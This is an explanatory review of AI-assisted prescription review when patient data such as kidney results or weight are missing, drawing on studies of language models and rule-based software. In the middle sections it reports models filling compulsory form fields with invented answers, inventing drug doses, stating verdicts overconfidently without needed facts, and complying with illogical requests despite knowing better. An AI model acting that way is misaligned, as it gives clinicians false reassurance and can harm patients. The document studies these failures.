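# Reporting missing patient information in AI prescription review

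## What prescription review checks and why patient data are missing

Prescription review means checking a prescription against the patient's data and drug knowledge before the patient gets the drug. Pharmacists also call it verification or auditing. It is required by law in China and Finland, and in the United States for patients on Medicaid, a public insurance programme. Under China's national standard (*医疗机构处方审核规范*, 2018, on gov.cn), a prescription must pass review before billing or dispensing. Software may assist, but the pharmacist remains responsible and must check by hand whatever the software cannot.

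Software often cannot complete a check because it lacks a fact about the patient, such as weight, a kidney test result or the reason for the drug. An information gap is a fact about the patient that a check needs but the available record does not supply in usable form. When there is a gap, the software can assume a plausible value and give a verdict, or it can withhold the verdict and report what is missing.

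Prescribing errors cause considerable harm. Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, a review for the World Health Organization, pooled 100 studies covering 487,162 patients. About one patient in 20 had suffered preventable harm from medication, and roughly a quarter of that harm was severe or life-threatening. About 53% of the preventable harm arose when a clinician ordered or prescribed the drug. Estimates of deaths are much less certain. For England, Bone (2026), in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*, gives an estimate that medication errors cause 712 deaths a year and contribute to 1,708 more, while Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, quote a range of 1,700 to 22,000 for the health service. All these totals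 cover medication errors of every kind, not only those caused by missing patient data.

### The checks and the data they need

Official lists of checks differ in detail but share a core.

| Check | Question for the pharmacist | Patient data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Does the patient have a condition that this drug treats? | Diagnosis or reason for the drug |
| Dose | Are the amount, frequency and duration right for this patient? | Age, weight, kidney function, sometimes liver function, the indication |
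| Contraindications | Does the patient have a condition that rules the drug out? | Diagnoses, medical history, some laboratory results |
| Special populations | Do age, pregnancy, breastfeeding or failing organs call for caution? | Age, pregnancy and breastfeeding status, kidney and liver function |
| Interactions | Does the drug clash with another that the patient takes? | Full list of current drugs, including those bought without a prescription |
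| Allergies | Has the patient reacted to this drug or a related one? | Known allergies and reactions, and a skin-test result where the drug requires one |
| Duplicate therapy | Does the patient already take the same or an equivalent drug? | Full list of current drugs and their ingredients |

In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) sorted prescription errors into fourteen types to test AI models. Prescribing aspirin to a patient with an active peptic ulcer is one of their examples of a contraindication. Prescribing paracetamol alongside a cold remedy that already contains it is a duplication. A reviewer can mostly catch some other errors on their list, such as the wrong fluid for diluting an injection, from the prescription and the drug's labelling.

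How much patient data a check needs depends on how strictly the check is defined, as dose shows most clearly. The Medicaid rule, *Prospective drug review* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines an incorrect dose as one outside the daily range in predetermined standards. The daily dose is the strength times the quantity dispensed, divided by the days' supply, so calculating it requires neither the patient's weight nor a laboratory result. This calculation is little help to a pharmacist checking a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies with the indication, age, weight and kidney function, and the criteria differ from one DOAC to the next, as van Paassen, Deneer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Access to clinical data for direct oral anticoagulant prescriptions in community pharmacy*. A dose within the standard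 range can still be too high for someone whose kidneys are failing. Dosing criteria usually express kidney function as creatinine clearance, an estimate in millilitres per minute.

Koike, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, give an idea of which data help pharmacists catch errors in practice. They reviewed pharmacists' interventions at a Japanese teaching hospital from April 2019 to March 2020. Of 9,774 interventions, 3,372 relied on patient information already in the hospital's computer system, and 1,352 of those ended in a corrected prescription. Pharmacists used laboratory results in 2,526 of the 3,372, including kidney function in 1,248. They used weight in 608, allergies in 204 and other drugs in 136.

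Part of that imbalance comes from the hospital's software, which alerted prescribers to allergies and interactions but not to problems with laboratory results, weight or medical history. Errors involving those data therefore reached the pharmacists without having been flagged. Laboratory queries also led to a correction less often than the others, 35.4% of the time against 55.4% for weight. Cancer drugs lower the laboratory figure because pharmacists routinely check blood results for them, and only 14.2% of those queries led to a correction.

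### Rule-based software and language models

*Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) describes clinical decision support as combining patient-specific information with clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care. Established systems apply rules to coded fields. For example, a rule might trigger an alert when the drug is a certain anticoagulant and the creatinine clearance is below 30. If the clearance field is empty, the rule's condition is not met, and no alert appears unless someone has written a separate rule for the empty field.

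Some hospitals do write such rules. In a 2024 survey of Dutch hospitals, *Adoption of antithrombotic stewardship and utilization of clinical decision support systems*, four of twelve respondents had an alert that checked both whether a DOAC patient's kidney function, weight or age was on record and whether the dose was right for it. The survey classed alerts that used two or three patient characteristics as basic and those that used five or more as advanced.

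Other rule-based systems have far less patient data. Texas HHSC's *Prospective Drug Utilization Review* describes a Medicaid claims system that screens for interactions, duplicate therapy and excessive doses, using the prescriptions that three state programmes have paid for. The system has no record of allergies, diagnoses or drugs that the patient paid for privately, so the pharmacy has to consult its own records as well.

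The newer kind of software uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read records and write assessments. The developer decides what text to give it. Normand and colleagues took coded records from general practices and hospitals in north-west England, turned each patient's history into a chronological document and gave it to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The model returned a yes-or-no flag for intervention, a probability, a list of issues with the evidence for each, and proposed actions. It had no drug reference to consult, and it received no doctors' notes because the export contained only coded entries.

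Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, supplied much less: sex, age, diagnosis, a line of notes for things like weight and allergy history, and the prescription itself. In April 2026 they gave five chatbots (gpt-4o-mini, deepseek-chat, kimi-k2, qwen3.5-plus and doubao-seed-2-0-pro) 100 competition cases in this format. They instructed the models to list every problem in the prescription, or to state that they had found no obvious problem. Yang and colleagues used a similar format for their written questions, after discarding those with missing information. Neither set of instructions gave the model a way to report that it lacked the data for a check.

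Both schemes make a partial exception for allergy tests. They count a missing test record as an error when the drug requires a test, which comes close to reporting a gap. Huang and colleagues had two such items among 270, and the five models together made one of ten possible detections. Two items are very weak evidence, and developers have since released stronger models.

Some developers combine the two approaches. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, which stores numerical drug limits in database tables and the relations between drugs and conditions in a graph, then has an LLM verify each prescription against both. Its developers report an F1 score, a combined measure of missed problems and false alarms, 13.4% higher than traditional decision support. This hybrid design makes the drug knowledge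 more dependable, but the patient data still have to come from the record.

### Why the data are missing

Van Paassen and colleagues studied 583 first-time DOAC prescriptions logged by 92 Dutch community pharmacies between February and September 2023. Weight was missing from 73.9% of them, the indication from 64.0%, the planned duration from 46.3% and kidney function from 44.8%. Only about 7% had all four. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because participants may have been more likely to log incomplete prescriptions than complete ones. The rates also describe only what was missing from the prescription itself, and the pharmacy sometimes had the information on its own computer.

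The missing information probably exists in most cases but has not reached the pharmacy. When the Dutch pharmacists looked for a kidney result, they got one 81.3% of the time, and they got indication and weight about 85% of the time. *Identifying patient data that should be available in community pharmacies* (Laakso, Kallio and colleagues, 2026) reports that pharmacists in Finland must review dose, indication, interactions, duplicates and possible overuse, but the only health records they can see are prescriptions and reimbursement data. For anything else, they ask the patient or contact the care team. The study's expert panel of 20 clinical pharmacists ranked diagnoses, kidney function and blood pressure highest among the data pharmacies should have.

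Focus group participants in *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of medication safety recommendations*, published in April 2026, gave several reasons why patient information doesn't get through. Hospitals, general practices and pharmacies use different computer systems that exchange little data. Discharge letters arrive late and incomplete, privacy rules limit sharing, and nobody has a reliable list of the medicines patients buy over the counter. Prescribers also often saw no need for the pharmacist to have the indication.

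Rules on pharmacy records do not always cover the patient data that prescription review needs. Medicaid rules in the eCFR require pharmacists to make a reasonable effort to keep a profile of each patient, with date of birth, significant medical history, known allergies and a full list of drugs. The required minimum does not include weight or laboratory results. China's standard, however, calls for hospitals to give the reviewing pharmacist laboratory data, along with present and past illnesses, previous drugs and allergies.

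Patient information can also be in the right record but in a form that the checking software can't use. At the Japanese hospital, an allergy alert appeared only if someone had registered the allergy under a drug code, so an allergy written as a sentence in a note would not have triggered one. An LLM could read that sentence if it received the notes. The LLM in the English study did not receive them, so it could not see any weight, symptom or reason for a drug that a doctor had recorded only in prose.

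Finally, the data may not exist. A patient who has had no blood test has no creatinine result in any system, and somebody has to order one. The Dutch pharmacists failed to obtain 32 of the 171 kidney results they sought, but van Paassen and colleagues do not separate tests that nobody had done from results that nobody could reach, so it is hard to say how common missing tests are. An old result may or may not be usable. One pharmacist they interviewed would accept a kidney value a year and a half old if it was well above the threshold for a lower dose, but wanted a new one if it was close to the threshold.

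### Three responses to a gap

An 82-year-old man might have a new prescription for ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that can further damage failing kidneys. His record lists his age, allergies and other drugs, but no kidney test result.

The software might assume normal kidney function and report that it found no problem. Filling in a missing value with an assumed one is called imputation, and here the software does it without telling the user. The pharmacist sees the same message that a normal laboratory result would have produced. If the man's creatinine clearance is actually 25, the result is wrong and nothing on the screen gives the pharmacist a reason to doubt it. The Chinese rule that pharmacists must check by hand what the software cannot doesn't help, because the software has presented the check as done.

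The program might instead display "unable to assess this prescription" and stop. Withholding a verdict, with or without a reason, is called abstention. This message is at least accurate, but the pharmacist cannot tell whether the problem is a missing kidney result, weight or diagnosis, or a fault in the program, and has to repeat the whole review to find out. A pharmacist who sees the message often enough may well start clicking past it, as people do with any warning that is rarely useful (alert fatigue).

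A gap report is an abstention that states what information is missing, which check needs it and how to get it. For this patient, it might read: "The kidney safety of ibuprofen was not checked because there is no creatinine result on record. The laboratory system may have one, or the prescriber could order a blood test." The AI can still give verdicts on allergy and duplicate therapy because the record contains the information those checks need.

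Naming the missing item matters because pharmacists get different items from different sources. When the Dutch pharmacists needed a weight, they asked the patient in 52 of 101 cases. For the indication, they split their questions about evenly between patients and prescribers. For kidney function, they asked the patient in only 3 of 171 cases and otherwise went mostly to a computer system, an outside laboratory or the prescriber. A pharmacist who sees only "unable to assess" cannot tell whether to ask the patient or call the hospital. The Alabama Administrative Code directs Medicaid pharmacists to consult the patient or the provider about an absent diagnosis or allergy history if they judge the information essential, and they cannot make that judgment without knowing which item is missing.

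A pharmacist may also reasonably decide not to look up missing data. In the Dutch study, pharmacists sought extra data for 281 prescriptions and changed 14 of them (5%). One interviewee said that for patients under 80 the additional data often make little difference, depending on the DOAC. A system that reported every empty field would lead pharmacists to look up many results that don't change the prescription.

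## How language models go wrong on incomplete medication records

The English primary care study by Normand and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on how an LLM handles gaps in real patient records. Their model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged every patient who had a prescribing problem, but its output was fully correct for only 46.9% of patients. In about three in ten of its failures, it recommended a change when it should have gathered more information first.

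### The NHS study

Normand and colleagues chose 300 patients for review from a test set of 200,000 adults. One hundred met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule that identifies a known hazard such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred met none of the indicators but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of drugs and recent contact with their general practice. The last hundred also met none, and the model had flagged half of them and cleared the other half. The researchers then excluded 23 patients because of poor data or too little information, which left 277. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of clinical accuracy, but review software most needs to abstain when a patient's record has too little information, so the results may understate the problem.

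A clinician with expertise in medication safety read the same coded histories as the model and graded its output. The clinician judged that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the model flagged all 206. It identified the full list of problems correctly for 121 of them, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right action. The other 71 patients had no such problem, and the model correctly did not flag 59 of them. In total, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients.

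The perfect detection rate is probably too high. The clinician saw the model's output while grading, which makes it easy to agree with a plausible claim or overlook a problem the model didn't mention. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It repeated its original verdict 96.4% of the time for patients it had first flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had cleared. They calculated that a model this inconsistent should agree with a clinician's yes-or-no verdicts at most about 87.8% of the time. The actual agreement was 95.7%, and they interpreted the 7.9-point difference as the minimum that seeing the output had added. The grading also relied on a single clinician.

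The researchers counted 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Stopping a drug without finding out why the patient takes it |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old nearing the end of life |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths that make up one dose as a duplicate |
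| Factual error | 25 | Claiming that a brand of angina tablet contained clopidogrel |
| Right goal, unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once when the dose should come down over weeks |

In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model acted without gathering information it needed. In 12 of the 23 cases where it took an unsafe route to the right goal, it should have gathered information first. The sum, 54 of 178, is only a rough measure of how often an information gap led to a failure. In some of the 54, no particular fact was missing, but the model should have recommended consulting a specialist. Some failures with a different label also came from incomplete records.

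### Three patients

A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had recently started verapamil. Verapamil can worsen heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. The clinician agreed that the drug was a problem but considered it essential to find out first why she was taking it. She was probably taking it to control her heart rate, which could climb if she stopped without a replacement. The right response was to confirm the reason, consider safer alternatives and talk to a specialist.

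In another case, a 32-year-old woman was taking a combined contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy five months earlier. The model again recommended stopping the drug immediately. She might still have been pregnant, but if the pregnancy had ended, she could well have needed the pill. The record didn't show whether she was still pregnant, which somebody could have found out by asking her. A program that looked only for empty fields would have missed this gap, because the record contained a pregnancy entry.

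The third patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, high blood sugar and no insulin prescription on record. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably through a hospital-supplied pump. The general practice record did not include hospital supplies. Normand and colleagues classed the error as a misunderstanding of how UK care works, but missing information also contributed. The model treated the lack of a prescription in one record as proof that she had no insulin, and following its advice could have led to a double dose.

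An experienced clinician also graded the harm that each failure would probably cause if someone followed the recommendation without further review. The clinician expected 48.3% of the failures to cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One, the verapamil case, could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death. These percentages cover failures of every kind. The researchers also warn that changes to long-term medicines may carry less risk of severe harm than urgent decisions do, so failures in an emergency department, for example, could be more harmful.

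### A prompt that discouraged questions

The instructions to the model probably contributed to these failures. They required interventions, defined as specific actions that directly resolve a safety concern, such as "Stop diltiazem" rather than "Review cardiac medications". Ordering a test counted only if no other action could resolve the issue, and referring the patient to a specialist counted only if the model also specified what needed to happen. By these rules, "find out why she takes verapamil" would have been a poor answer. One of the prompt's examples of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", though it concerned a patient who was also taking a beta-blocker. The model may have copied the example, but a single case is not enough to tell.

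Normand and colleagues wanted decisive answers, to avoid a model that told everyone to seek medical advice. They acknowledge that this may have made the model overconfident. They had less than a month between fixing the design and losing access to the data, so they had little chance to try other wording. The model also had to answer in one pass and could not ask questions. The 54 failures therefore reflect the prompt and the set-up as well as the model, and gpt-oss-120b might have done considerably better if the prompt had allowed it to report missing information.

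Changing the prompt may not be enough, though. The same prompt included an instruction to check whether each issue was current or historical, but the model still treated a pregnancy entry from five months earlier as current. The prompt also included an explanation that two prescriptions for one drug are often a deliberate way to reach a dose, but the model still flagged such pairs as mistakes.

More reasoning did not help either. On an automated version of the grading, scored from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b got 0.459 at medium reasoning and 0.435 at high. Three smaller open models scored between 0.196 and 0.334. The secure computing environment could not run the largest models of the time, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the 46.9% is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

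### When one patient fact changes

Models can also fail to use a fact they have. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, MedPIC-Bench, in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They wrote its 467 multiple-choice questions from published rules such as the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that are potentially inappropriate for older adults. In 284 questions, the patient's details are fixed. The other 183 change a detail such as age or kidney function so that a rule starts or stops applying, and keep everything else the same where possible.

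All 28 models did worse on the questions with a changed detail, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. On those questions, models were right 57.7% of the time when the rule applied and they had to raise a warning, but only 37.1% of the time when it no longer applied and they had to drop the warning.

In one question, a 73-year-old man has back pain and a creatinine clearance of 52, and the model must choose which of several painkillers needs a lower dose. Immediate-release tramadol should be reduced when clearance is below 30, so the correct answer is "None of the above." Lingshu-32B, an open medical model, cited the clearance of 52 and wrote that this answer was correct. It then added that tramadol can accumulate in people with moderate kidney impairment, and chose tramadol. This pattern was common. When a detail was changed so that a warning no longer applied and models wrongly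 kept the warning, their written reasoning mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time. In 69.8% of the wrong answers, they picked the same drugs as before the change.

Hou and colleagues argue that models have learned a strong link between a drug and its risk but are less reliable about the conditions that limit when a warning applies. Their results by type of patient detail fit this explanation. Models did well on pregnancy (84.5%), where a single fact often points to a familiar warning. They did much worse on kidney and dose thresholds (51.5%) and on rules that depend on another medical condition (30.0%). The training text may be the cause. Articles and leaflets repeat that tramadol calls for caution in kidney disease, but far fewer discuss the patients to whom the caution doesn't apply. This is a guess, because the study did not examine the training text.

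The answer format may also explain part of the difference. When a rule stops applying, the correct choice is often "None of the above", an option models have trouble with in general. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment on medical exam questions in which making it the correct answer cut accuracy, in one case from 85% to 60%. A model could therefore do badly on these questions even if it has no particular tendency to stick to drug warnings.

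The imbalance also doesn't appear in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 28 models, did slightly better at dropping warnings (77.9%) than at raising them (74.6%), but it got both versions of a question right in only 48.3% of pairs. Training on medical text helped but did not remove the problem. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, was right 32.4% of the time when a rule no longer applied, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary version. It was still far more accurate when the rule did apply (76.1%).

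MedPIC-Bench always supplies the patient detail that the rule needs, so it does not test missing data directly, but it does suggest what might happen. If a model warns about tramadol whether the clearance is 25 or 52, it will probably also warn when no clearance is on record, and the pharmacist will not be able to tell from the warning that the kidney check had no data. The danger here would be a false alarm, rather than the false reassurance in the case of the man with the ibuprofen prescription. Which error a model tends towards probably depends on the drug and the prompt.

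### Removing information on purpose

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested models more directly by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good response would point out that something was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. Other companies' models judged the answers and rated them unjustifiably confident 8% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model than the other three.

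These rates may be too low. When two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 answers, one found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%. The AI judges rated between 66% and 84% of the same answers appropriate. The messages were also cut crudely. The sample came from 33 messages, of which 24 broke off mid-word and 14 were still answerable. Models may well find a missing creatinine result harder to notice than a message that stops mid-word, because the patient record still looks normal.

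Afrasyab also removed the patient description from 100 medical exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Although the prompt included a notice that such an option might be there, the models still chose a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time. The same four models had scored between 92% and 96% on the full questions, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

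Small models do far worse than large ones. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on altered medical questions. The models had the option to abstain but did so at most 7.7% of the time. The questions differ too much from those given to the large models for an exact comparison, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should not expect it to behave like a large one.

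None of these questions is specifically about reviewing a prescription. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had LLMs act as doctors for simulated patients and turned the LLMs' mistakes into short test scenarios, 211 of which medical experts confirmed. Several scenarios concern questions a doctor should ask before prescribing. The table below gives six models' results on three of them.

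| What the model should have done | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Establish the patient's drug allergies | All six |
| Ask about kidney and liver history | Gemini 2.5 Pro only |
| Take a full history to make sure the medication is safe | None |

The other five models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large. Perhaps models routinely ask about allergies because the question is standard in medical conversation, while kidney function comes up less often. The difference could also be chance, since each row has only one scenario. Proniakin and colleagues kept only scenarios in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so the pass rates do not measure how often models make these mistakes in general. GPT-5.2, a newer model, passed eight of the 12 scenarios about medication safety assessment, and the other 11 models passed between one and five.

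Two comparisons from 2026 test medication review itself but provide less evidence about missing data. In the Chinese study by Huang and colleagues, the best model, kimi-k2, found 70.4% of the known problems and gpt-4o-mini found 45.2%. Average detection was low for cancer prescriptions (47.1%) and children's prescriptions (50.6%), which the researchers partly attribute to the absence of data such as kidney results and body surface area. That explanation is not very convincing, because the known problems came from the official answer list of a competition in which pharmacists had to find them from the same text. A better test would have included prescriptions for which the correct answer was that there was too little information to judge.

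*Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* reports a test of five models, run in April and May 2026, on 50 fictional patients with chronic kidney disease (CKD), each taking 8 to 12 drugs. Rates of safety-critical omissions ranged from 22% to 48% across the models. Rates of invented content ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 54% for DeepSeek R1, and the inventions included maximum doses and guideline references that do not exist. Inventing a maximum dose is an error about the drug, unlike inventing a patient's kidney result.

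### Why models guess

An LLM first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. If most of those examples pair a complete case with a confident answer, the model will learn to answer confidently even when a case is incomplete. This is a reasonable explanation for much of the behaviour described above, but none of these studies tested it by changing how a model was trained.

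Some related evidence suggests that models go along with requests even when they know enough to object. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes an experiment with three GPT models and two Llama models. All five could match drugs' brand names to their generic names. The researchers then gave them 50 illogical requests, such as to write a note advising people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol has new side effects, although the two are the same drug. The models overwhelmingly complied. A request to review a prescription without a kidney result is similar because producing a review looks helpful. However, that request is less obviously absurd, and the experiment did not include missing data.

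Scoring can also reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and minus *c* points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. If the penalty is nine points, a guess raises it only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Huang and colleagues gave a point for each known problem that a model found and did not penalize false findings in the main score. A developer who chose a model on that score could pick one that guesses a lot, although nobody has shown that this happens with prescription software.

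The evidence on output formats is stronger. Developers often require a model to fill in a form with fixed fields so that other software can read the result. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on input that did not contain the answers to certain fields. It compared ordinary prose, a form with a value for "no evidence", and a form where every field was compulsory and had no such value. On the last form, all nine open models and GPT-5.5 made up an answer every time.

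GPT-5.5 invented a customer's sentiment in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list. But when it had to supply customer quotes in a free-text field, it invented none in 20 trials and wrote disclaimers instead.

The NHS study used a compulsory form, and neither its yes-or-no flag nor its probability had a value for "cannot tell". The model could have mentioned a missing fact in the free-text summary, but software that read only the flag would have missed it. *PhantomFill* dealt with customer feedback, and it is unknown whether the form caused any of the 54 failures. Giving the same records to the same model with and without a "cannot tell" value would be a fairly easy way to find out.

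A model can fill in a form in the required format and still get its contents wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models that followed the format more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Adding a place to record missing information doesn't fully solve the problem. When the form in *PhantomFill* included a "no evidence" value, the nine open models still made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. Models can also make the opposite mistake and abstain when the available data are enough to answer the question. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) was designed to test whether models can recognize when this is the case.

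## Working out which patient data each check needs

Before software can report that a creatinine result is missing, it has to identify that the check needs one. Most of the models described above had no list of required data to compare with the record, so they had to identify each gap unprompted. A developer can build such a list from drug rules by going through each rule's conditions and noting the patient fact that each one refers to.

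### One rule worked by hand

Apixaban, a DOAC, makes a good example because its main dosing rule is short. The US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* as revised in April 2025, sets the usual dose at 5 mg twice a day for preventing strokes in adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of these criteria:

- age of 80 or over
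- weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine, a blood test result that rises as the kidneys fail, of 1.5 mg/dL or more

The lower dose applies when the patient meets at least two of the three criteria for age, weight and creatinine. To apply the rule, a reviewer needs the indication, age, weight and serum creatinine.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has a prescription for 5 mg twice a day. She weighs 71 kg and has no creatinine result on record. *A* is 1, *W* is 0 and *C* is unknown, so the total is either 1 or 2 and the right dose is either 5 mg or 2.5 mg. The dose check has to abstain, and the gap report should list serum creatinine. For a 72-year-old of the same weight, the total could not reach 2, so the missing result would not affect the dose.

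That covers one dosing rule. The rest of the label adds many more conditions.

| Condition in the apixaban label | Patient data needed |
|---|---|
| For treating a blood clot, 10 mg twice a day for seven days, then 5 mg | Indication, date treatment started |
| After joint replacement, 35 days of treatment for a hip and 12 for a knee | Type and date of surgery |
| Ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir halves a dose of 5 or 10 mg, and patients on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination | Current drugs |
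| Avoid with rifampin, carbamazepine, phenytoin or St John's wort | Current drugs, including herbal products |
| Not recommended in severe liver impairment | Liver function |
| Not recommended in pregnancy or while breastfeeding | Pregnancy and breastfeeding status |
| Not recommended with an artificial heart valve or one form of antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder | Medical history |
| Contraindicated during active bleeding or after a severe reaction to apixaban | Current bleeding, allergies |

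A full review of this one drug needs more than a dozen facts about the patient. Some of them, such as whether the patient takes St John's wort, are unlikely to be in any pharmacy's computer.

The list also has to name the exact quantity and its unit. The rule for atrial fibrillation uses serum creatinine, while many other dosing rules use creatinine clearance. If a developer records the requirement only as "kidney function", the software may accept a clearance of 45 as sufficient, although that doesn't show whether the creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dL. Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and in that unit the threshold is about 133.

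When a check uses a calculated value, the software needs the inputs to the formula. For children aged two or over, the apixaban label advises against the drug if the estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30. The estimate is 0.413 times height in centimetres divided by serum creatinine in mg/dL. A child's record may have a recent creatinine result but no height, in which case the pharmacist needs a height measurement rather than a blood test.

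Whether a check needs one fact can depend on another. When an adult takes apixaban to treat a clot in the leg or lung, the FDA label recommends no dose adjustment for kidney impairment. Creatinine therefore matters for the dose in atrial fibrillation but not in clot treatment. If both the indication and creatinine are missing, software should probably request the indication first, since creatinine may then be unnecessary.

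Finally, the label gives no dosing recommendation for patients with moderate liver impairment because there is too little clinical experience. If the 82-year-old woman had this condition, another test would not settle her dose. Software should report this as a gap in drug knowledge rather than prompt the pharmacist to look for more patient data.

### Rules that software can already read

Working through labels by hand is slow, but software can produce the list of required data if someone has already written the rule in a structured form. The Netherlands has a national database of such rules, the G-Standaard. Sirks and Tiggelaar (2024) explain its structure in *MFB Structuur en processen IR V-2-7-1*, a guide for software developers. Each rule is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The database stores a question in parts, including the patient fact it concerns, an operator such as "less than"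 and a value to compare with. A program can therefore list the data a rule needs by looking up the patient fact for each of its questions, without interpreting any text.

Another table links these facts to standard medical codes, which helps the program find them in a record. The database also has a field for the number of days a laboratory value remains valid. As of September 2024 that field was empty, so developers had to decide for themselves how old a kidney result could be.

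HL7, an organization that sets standards for exchanging health records, has defined a similar operation for general use. It takes a computer-readable rule and lists all the data needed by the rule and anything the rule depends on, merging overlapping items. In HL7's example, a rule about Zika virus, the list includes basic patient details, pregnancy, confirmed signs and symptoms, and an exposure assessment with the status "final", which excludes drafts. The list is flat, so it doesn't show which items are needed only for certain patients. For apixaban, it would include creatinine for every adult, even those taking the drug for a clot.

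Pharmacies were using rules about missing data well before LLMs could review prescriptions. Heringa, van de Steeg-van Gompel and Bouvy (2017) studied one such project in *Medisch-farmaceutische beslisregels en nierfunctiemeting in de openbare apotheek*. The project covered eleven drugs, including seven antibiotics. When a patient had a prescription for one of them, the software searched for a kidney result from the past 56 weeks. It compared any result it found with a cut-off of 30 mL/min for the antibiotics or 50 mL/min for the other drugs. If it found none and the patient was 70 or over, it prompted the pharmacist to look for a result elsewhere and to measure kidney function if necessary.

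If the patient was under 70 and had no result, the software displayed nothing. In effect, it treated these patients' kidney function as adequate, which is a form of imputation. This is reasonable for most of them and avoids many alerts, but a 60-year-old with undiagnosed kidney disease would get no warning. Even with the age limit, 336 pharmacies handled 27,307 alerts in nine months and changed 427 prescriptions. Those totals include alerts about known kidney impairment as well as missing results.

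The project's developers had to choose the drugs, the age limit and the cut-offs themselves. Doing this for every drug and every condition in its label would take far more work. Much of the newer research therefore uses LLMs to turn drug information written in prose into structured rules.

### Rx Strategist, an earlier system

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe one of the earlier attempts in *Rx Strategist*. They collected information on about 1,800 active ingredients and used a language model to build a graph linking drugs to the diseases they treat and the recommended doses. Given a prescription, the system checks whether each drug suits the diagnosis, looks up the dose for the patient's age group and disease, and gives a verdict. The underlying model was GPT-4o-mini.

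The prescriptions did not come with detailed patient histories, so Phan and colleagues treated the usual starting dose as correct and flagged any other dose for a closer look. This method flags a dose that a doctor has rightly lowered for a patient with failing kidneys, but misses the error when a doctor overlooks the kidneys and prescribes the usual dose. The system reports "No dosage information available" when the graph has no dose for a drug, but it has no equivalent message when a patient's weight or kidney result is missing.

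On 20 prescriptions from Vietnamese hospitals, Rx Strategist was right about 75.93% of the drugs, the same as a pharmacist with five years' experience. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, got 74.07% without the graph, but 20 prescriptions are too few to tell which of the two systems is more accurate.

In one review, Llama assessed a prescription for a 45-year-old man with diabetes and hepatitis B. It included metformin and tenofovir, two drugs whose safe use depends on kidney function. Llama's summary of the patient contained no kidney result, and the prompt had asked for close attention to kidney failure, but the model rated both drugs appropriate. It then advised monitoring kidney function, "especially with the use of Tenofovir and Metformin". The model evidently had the relevant drug knowledge, but it treated the kidney test as something to do later, even though its ratings depended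 on the result.

### How PharmGraph-Auditor works

PharmGraph-Auditor, which its developers described in March 2026, is designed to report missing patient data. It outputs a set of audit findings and a set of information gaps.

The system's database tables suit numerical rules, such as the dose for a given age and creatinine clearance, because a database can compare numbers exactly. The system's graph links each drug to its ingredients and each ingredient to its class. The system can follow those links to connect a patient's penicillin allergy to a prescription for amoxicillin.

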